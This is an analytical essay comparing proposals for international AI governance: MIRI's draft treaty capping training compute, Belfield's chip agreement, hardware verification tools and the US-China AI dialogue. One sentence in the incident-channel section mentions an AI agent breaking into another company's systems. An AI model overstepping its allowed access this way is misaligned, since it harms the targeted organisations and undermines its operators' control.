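Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, propose the strictest design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full treaty text under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to control it. They think this could take decades and admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

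The two countries would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. It could lower a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join the agreement and suggest amendments, but the council could amend it without their votes.

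The draft bans training new models with more than 10^24 operations. That limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of the American states', neither of which bans training. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need advance approval. Existing models may keep running, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025, but developers may not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

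The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 10^24 operations four years from now would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. They say that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the compute limit last.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that builds on existing chip controls. It would need only a few founders: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A new international agency would certify that a country regulates frontier AI properly, and the founders would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to certified countries. A country that refused to comply would lose access to new chips, but could regain it by complying.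 Belfield thinks refusal would soon hurt the country, because chips go out of date too quickly for it to rely on a stockpile.

Belfield expects the system to grow slowly, perhaps over decades. Chipmakers and cloud companies would first record who owns each advanced chip, and auditors would later check the records at random. Chips with built-in security features would come next, and the founders would withhold chips from countries outside the system only after that. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger about the export controls and Western fears of espionage. But his plan would offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the 2024 controls did not.

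That offer has since lost some of its value. Belfield wrote that the controls had enough support in both American parties to continue for the foreseeable future. They have continued, but in January 2026 Washington set conditions for selling China the H200 that had nothing to do with how China regulates AI training. This leaves Washington with less access to offer in exchange for regulation.

Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare three regimes that governments could deliberately set up to govern states' military use of AI, but do not draft a treaty. In the first, a few great powers would keep the technology to themselves, agree on norms for using it and stop it from spreading, while giving other countries access to AI services as compensation. In the second, states or an international agency would supervise AI development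 everywhere and enforce limits on it. In the third, one organisation would hold a monopoly on the most advanced AI, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for nuclear materials.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues find a strong historical precedent only for non-proliferation. They know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than verified limits, but it might erode national sovereignty. They conclude that it is too early to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly is most feasible. They slightly overstate the evidence for non-proliferation, because they call the Wassenaar Arrangement very successful without discussing how Russia has used its veto there since 2022.

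| Design | Founders | What it limits | How it is checked | What happens to refusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Training above 10^24 operations and research that would weaken the limit | Chip register, inspectors on site, national intelligence services | No chips, then sanctions, and force as a last resort |
| Belfield | The United States and allied chip producers | Chip sales to countries without certified regulation | International agency, chip registry, random audits | No large purchases of advanced chips |
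| Emery‑Xu and colleagues: non-proliferation | A few great powers | Spread of the technology beyond them | Mostly export controls | Export controls and other pressure |
| The same: verified limits | States or an international agency | Development in every country | Intrusive monitoring | Other states retaliate or stop cooperating |
| The same: monopoly | One organisation or state | Frontier development by anyone else | Watching for rival projects | The monopolist keeps them out |

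Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a founding group between the first two in the table: the United States, China and every other country that can make advanced chips. They would create an agency to limit computation, and export controls would keep the best hardware from countries that stayed out. Taiwan and the Netherlands would therefore help write the rules, whereas under Scher and colleagues' proposal the United States and China would decide whether to admit them to the council.

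### One data centre under the MIRI draft

Suppose a Chilean company owns a data centre with 12,000 H100s, and Chile joins the agreement. Chile would have 120 days to enter the site in a register, with its location, the number and type of chips, any serial numbers and the connections between the chips. It would then have to update the entry every 90 days. This duty covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so it would apply to many universities but hardly any private individuals.

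The company would keep its chips, and a site this large could probably stay where it is. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s would have to move into larger monitored sites, where their owners could use them remotely. The company would need permission to sell any chips, and Chile would have to give at least 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had supervised its destruction.

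Inspectors would then monitor the data centre continuously. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the company's declared computations to see whether the results match. The company could go on answering users' questions with existing models. Inspectors could also slow the connections between the chips, which would hamper training much more than answering questions. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the company would have to switch them off.

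If a Chilean company wanted to train a Spanish-language chatbot with 5 × 10^23 operations, it would have to show its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. Either could refuse, and nothing in the draft treaty requires them to explain why. The company could lose a harmless project because of a quarrel between Washington and Beijing.

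The on-site inspectors would have to notice a breach quickly. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 12,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in about a day. A run of 10^26 operations would take more than three months, so the inspectors would have much longer to catch it.

An undeclared site is a harder case. Suppose a former employee reports that the company has another 1,000 H100s in a warehouse. China raises this with Chile, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is poor, China can request a "challenge inspection", a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The United States and China must both agree to it, and Chile must then open the warehouse within 24 hours. If Chile used all five days and the council decided at once, inspectors would be inside after six days, while the hidden chips would need almost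 twelve to reach 10^24 operations.

If the inspectors found a violation, the council could order closer monitoring, make Chile give up chips or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member with credible evidence could take such action without waiting for the council, if it was necessary and proportionate. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

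The procedure works much less well if the suspected warehouse is in China or the United States. Because the council decides by consensus, either founder could block a challenge inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. The other founder would have to rely on its intelligence services, which the draft protects from interference, and on the threat of Protective Actions. An American strike on a Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power, and few people in either government would trust a clause requiring the victim not to regard it as a provocation.

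To leave the treaty, a country would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before it left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal rules are hard to enforce, citing North Korea. They mention stronger options that their draft does not include, such as "kill switches" that would let each founder permanently disable the other's clusters.

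### What inspectors could check today

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 technical tools for monitoring chips, verifying claims about them and enforcing rules, and rated each on a four-point scale from usable now to speculative. His main finding is that the tools a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready. Existing laws do little to develop them, because the governments he examined rely on companies to report their own compute and have no independent technical way to check the figures.

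| Tool | What it can show | Ansari's rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Electricity monitoring | Where large sites are | Usable now for rough detection |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips are probably training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Needs some engineering |
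| Counters built into chips | How many operations the chips have done | Needs research and development |

A chip registry is mostly record-keeping. Belfield thinks a basic one would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It would work well for new chips but could miss those sold before it began. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and a treaty would have to find these chips too.

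Electricity use helps to find the biggest sites. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a cluster of 100,000 uses as much power as a small city, but a cluster of 1,000 uses only as much as 1,000 homes. Electricity figures also cannot show whether a computer is training a model or simulating the climate. Inspectors would need to know how often power monitoring raises a false alarm before accusing a government, but Ansari found no published study of this.

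Software can make that distinction better by combining power readings with other signs, such as memory use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it identified AI training correctly 95 percent of the time. However, nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their training runs, and a treaty has to work against those operators.

Location checks are closer to practical use, but Nvidia's software for them is optional, so an owner who doesn't want to be found can choose not to install it. A check that the owner can't avoid would have to be built into the hardware.

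*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI chips might be used to verify limits on training compute. A manufacturer would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor, and everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through that processor. The second processor could count operations and sign a statement that other governments could verify. By combining statements from many chips, a developer could prove that it trained a model with less than, say, 10^24 operations without revealing the exact number or how it built the model. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret signing key, and it could also destroy the chip.

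Governments could use the same device to enforce rules, for example by stopping chips from working in countries where they are not allowed, or by requiring several states to approve a large training run. The device could also stop a chip if its owner did not install an update every three months. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be public so that both Washington and Beijing could check it for backdoors. Both would also have to trust the factories that made the device.

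They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari points out that one processor guarding the whole chip is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. He cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. On that timeline, if companies had started in April 2026, treaty inspectors could rely on the counters between late 2031 and early 2034.

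Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about existing chips. They think that once secure monitoring has been developed, engineers could add it to these chips in one or two years, provided that inspectors already know where the chips are. Until then, their draft relies on people inside the data centres. A treaty could therefore begin before better hardware is available, but it would have to start with the intrusive inspections that great powers have resisted most.

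The delay could also matter because, Ansari warns, the supply chain may become less concentrated while engineers are still developing these tools. If China built most of its own chips by 2034, it would have to agree to put the devices in them, whereas today the United States and its allies could decide this for most of the world's AI chips. Ansari suggests accepting devices that reliably reveal tampering, like the seals on nuclear containers, even if they don't make it impossible.

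### Hidden chips, concentrated power and the leader's interest

The most technical objection to a worldwide limit is that clusters could be hidden. Scher and colleagues argue that sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They would rely on whistleblowers to expose many of the clusters that agencies miss, and would offer asylum to people who report violations and to their families.

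The draft treaty gives each country 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100s, but an appendix expects clusters of that size to take until the second year. The delay is less serious for the smallest clusters, because 16 chips would need about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. A site with 1,000 chips is more worrying, because it would pass that limit in only 12 days and reach 10^26 in a little over three years. Better training methods would shorten these times, so the danger from hidden chips depends on how well the ban on research works.

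Critics also fear that governments would abuse a central authority. The draft would let officials track chips, read training code and question researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control would give perhaps one to ten people immense power. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some publications, and that limits on the authority's powers could prevent abuse.

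Their reply is strong only for readers who expect superintelligence soon. Everyone else would be accepting a definite loss of freedom to prevent a danger that may never arise. The draft also deals mainly with governments abusing their own citizens, and less with the two founders abusing other countries. Washington and Beijing could together rewrite the treaty, and a member that disagreed could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters. Belfield's plan has a milder form of the same problem. He expects countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent a system that divides the world as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

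The hardest objection is that the country in the lead has little reason to accept a limit. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, but they argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify this and that leaders would act if they understood the danger. They think an American pause without China would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. This is a good reason to include China, but it does not show that Washington would rather stop than keep racing.

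Major powers have not clearly given up a technology this useful before, and this record, which Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe, counts against the draft. Its defenders can answer that no earlier technology threatened its owner in the same way. A country with more bombs than its rival could at least expect to control them. This reply would probably persuade a government that had seen a serious loss of control, but one that regards AI mainly as a source of wealth and military power has no such reason to stop.

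Belfield's design largely avoids this objection because it lets the leader keep its lead. The United States would have to regulate its own developers, but it could keep training larger models, and its companies would keep selling chips to most of the world. However, a safety race between American and Chinese developers could continue, so the agreement would give little protection to a country that thought the race itself was the danger.

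The MIRI draft may also be going out of date. Scher and colleagues built it around limits on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. They warned that if models became capable of this, a treaty would have to monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them, and that monitoring use is harder. Amodei says models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Coding is only part of research, but a treaty that let existing models run without restrictions would be riskier now than in 2025.

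### The dialogue and the incident channel

The talks between Washington and Beijing have been far less ambitious than the draft treaties. Scher and colleagues mention a 2024 agreement between the United States and China to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments went a step further. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

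The difference in terminology could matter if the talks ever get as far as drafting rules. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while the MIRI draft uses it for a system able to destroy humanity. Two governments could agree to prevent such a system while strongly encouraging AI in general. Scher and colleagues reduce the problem by presuming that any unauthorised training above their limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors can count operations without having to settle what the word means.

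An incident channel can be useful without any agreed limits. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick and believable explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel would help less if officials used it to deny real attacks, because the other side would soon stop believing them.

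Scher and colleagues sketch a route from such beginnings to their full treaty. The two countries would start with joint declarations and research on verification. They would then open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential information about their data centres each year, and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only after that. The arrangements announced in September, a channel and a dialogue, belong to the first part of this route. By themselves, they do not show either government where the other's chips are or require anyone to train a smaller model.

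The next exchange was due by November, the month of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Swapping lists of data centres would be the clearest sign of progress towards verification, because each government could check the other's list against its own satellite pictures. The two governments would also give away fairly little, since intelligence services probably know about most of the largest sites already. Another promise to keep talking would give away even less, but it would reveal little about whether either side was willing to accept inspections.

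That month Washington was also tightening its export controls with the BIS rule on rented chips. It can negotiate and restrict exports at the same time, as it did when it held nuclear talks with the Soviet Union while CoCom restricted trade. But China has less reason to reveal where its data centres are to a government that is trying to keep chips out of them. Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, as Belfield's plan would allow, but it would first have to decide whether it wanted China's cooperation on safety more than it wanted to stay ahead.

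### Two founders and everyone else

The strongest argument for joint founding is that the United States and China together could restrain nearly all of today's leading developers and close off other countries' main alternative to American chips. The United States can deny China chips but cannot control what Chinese developers train. China has that control, though it cannot deny chips to anyone else on a large scale. If the two acted together, a government that Nvidia refused to supply could not turn to Huawei.

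Scher and colleagues think the two founders would need this power over others. If they stopped only their own developers, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The founders would be imposing the regime on third countries, even though they had negotiated it with each other.

The founders would still depend on a few other governments. Under the MIRI draft, both the United States and China would have to approve any transfer of equipment for making AI chips. Beijing could therefore block the sale of an ASML machine to a factory in Arizona. The Dutch government would have to give two foreign powers a veto over these exports. Taiwan's position would be more awkward, because China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear plants, but Beijing would still have a veto over the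 machines that TSMC needs.

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but they cooperated to impose the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rules on other countries while keeping their own nuclear weapons. In a similar bargain on AI, Washington and Beijing would stop dangerous models from reaching other countries and armed groups while each continued to develop its own. Both would gain even if neither trusted the other much. A joint halt to development would require each to believe that the other had stopped, and the tools to prove it without foreign inspectors are still years away.
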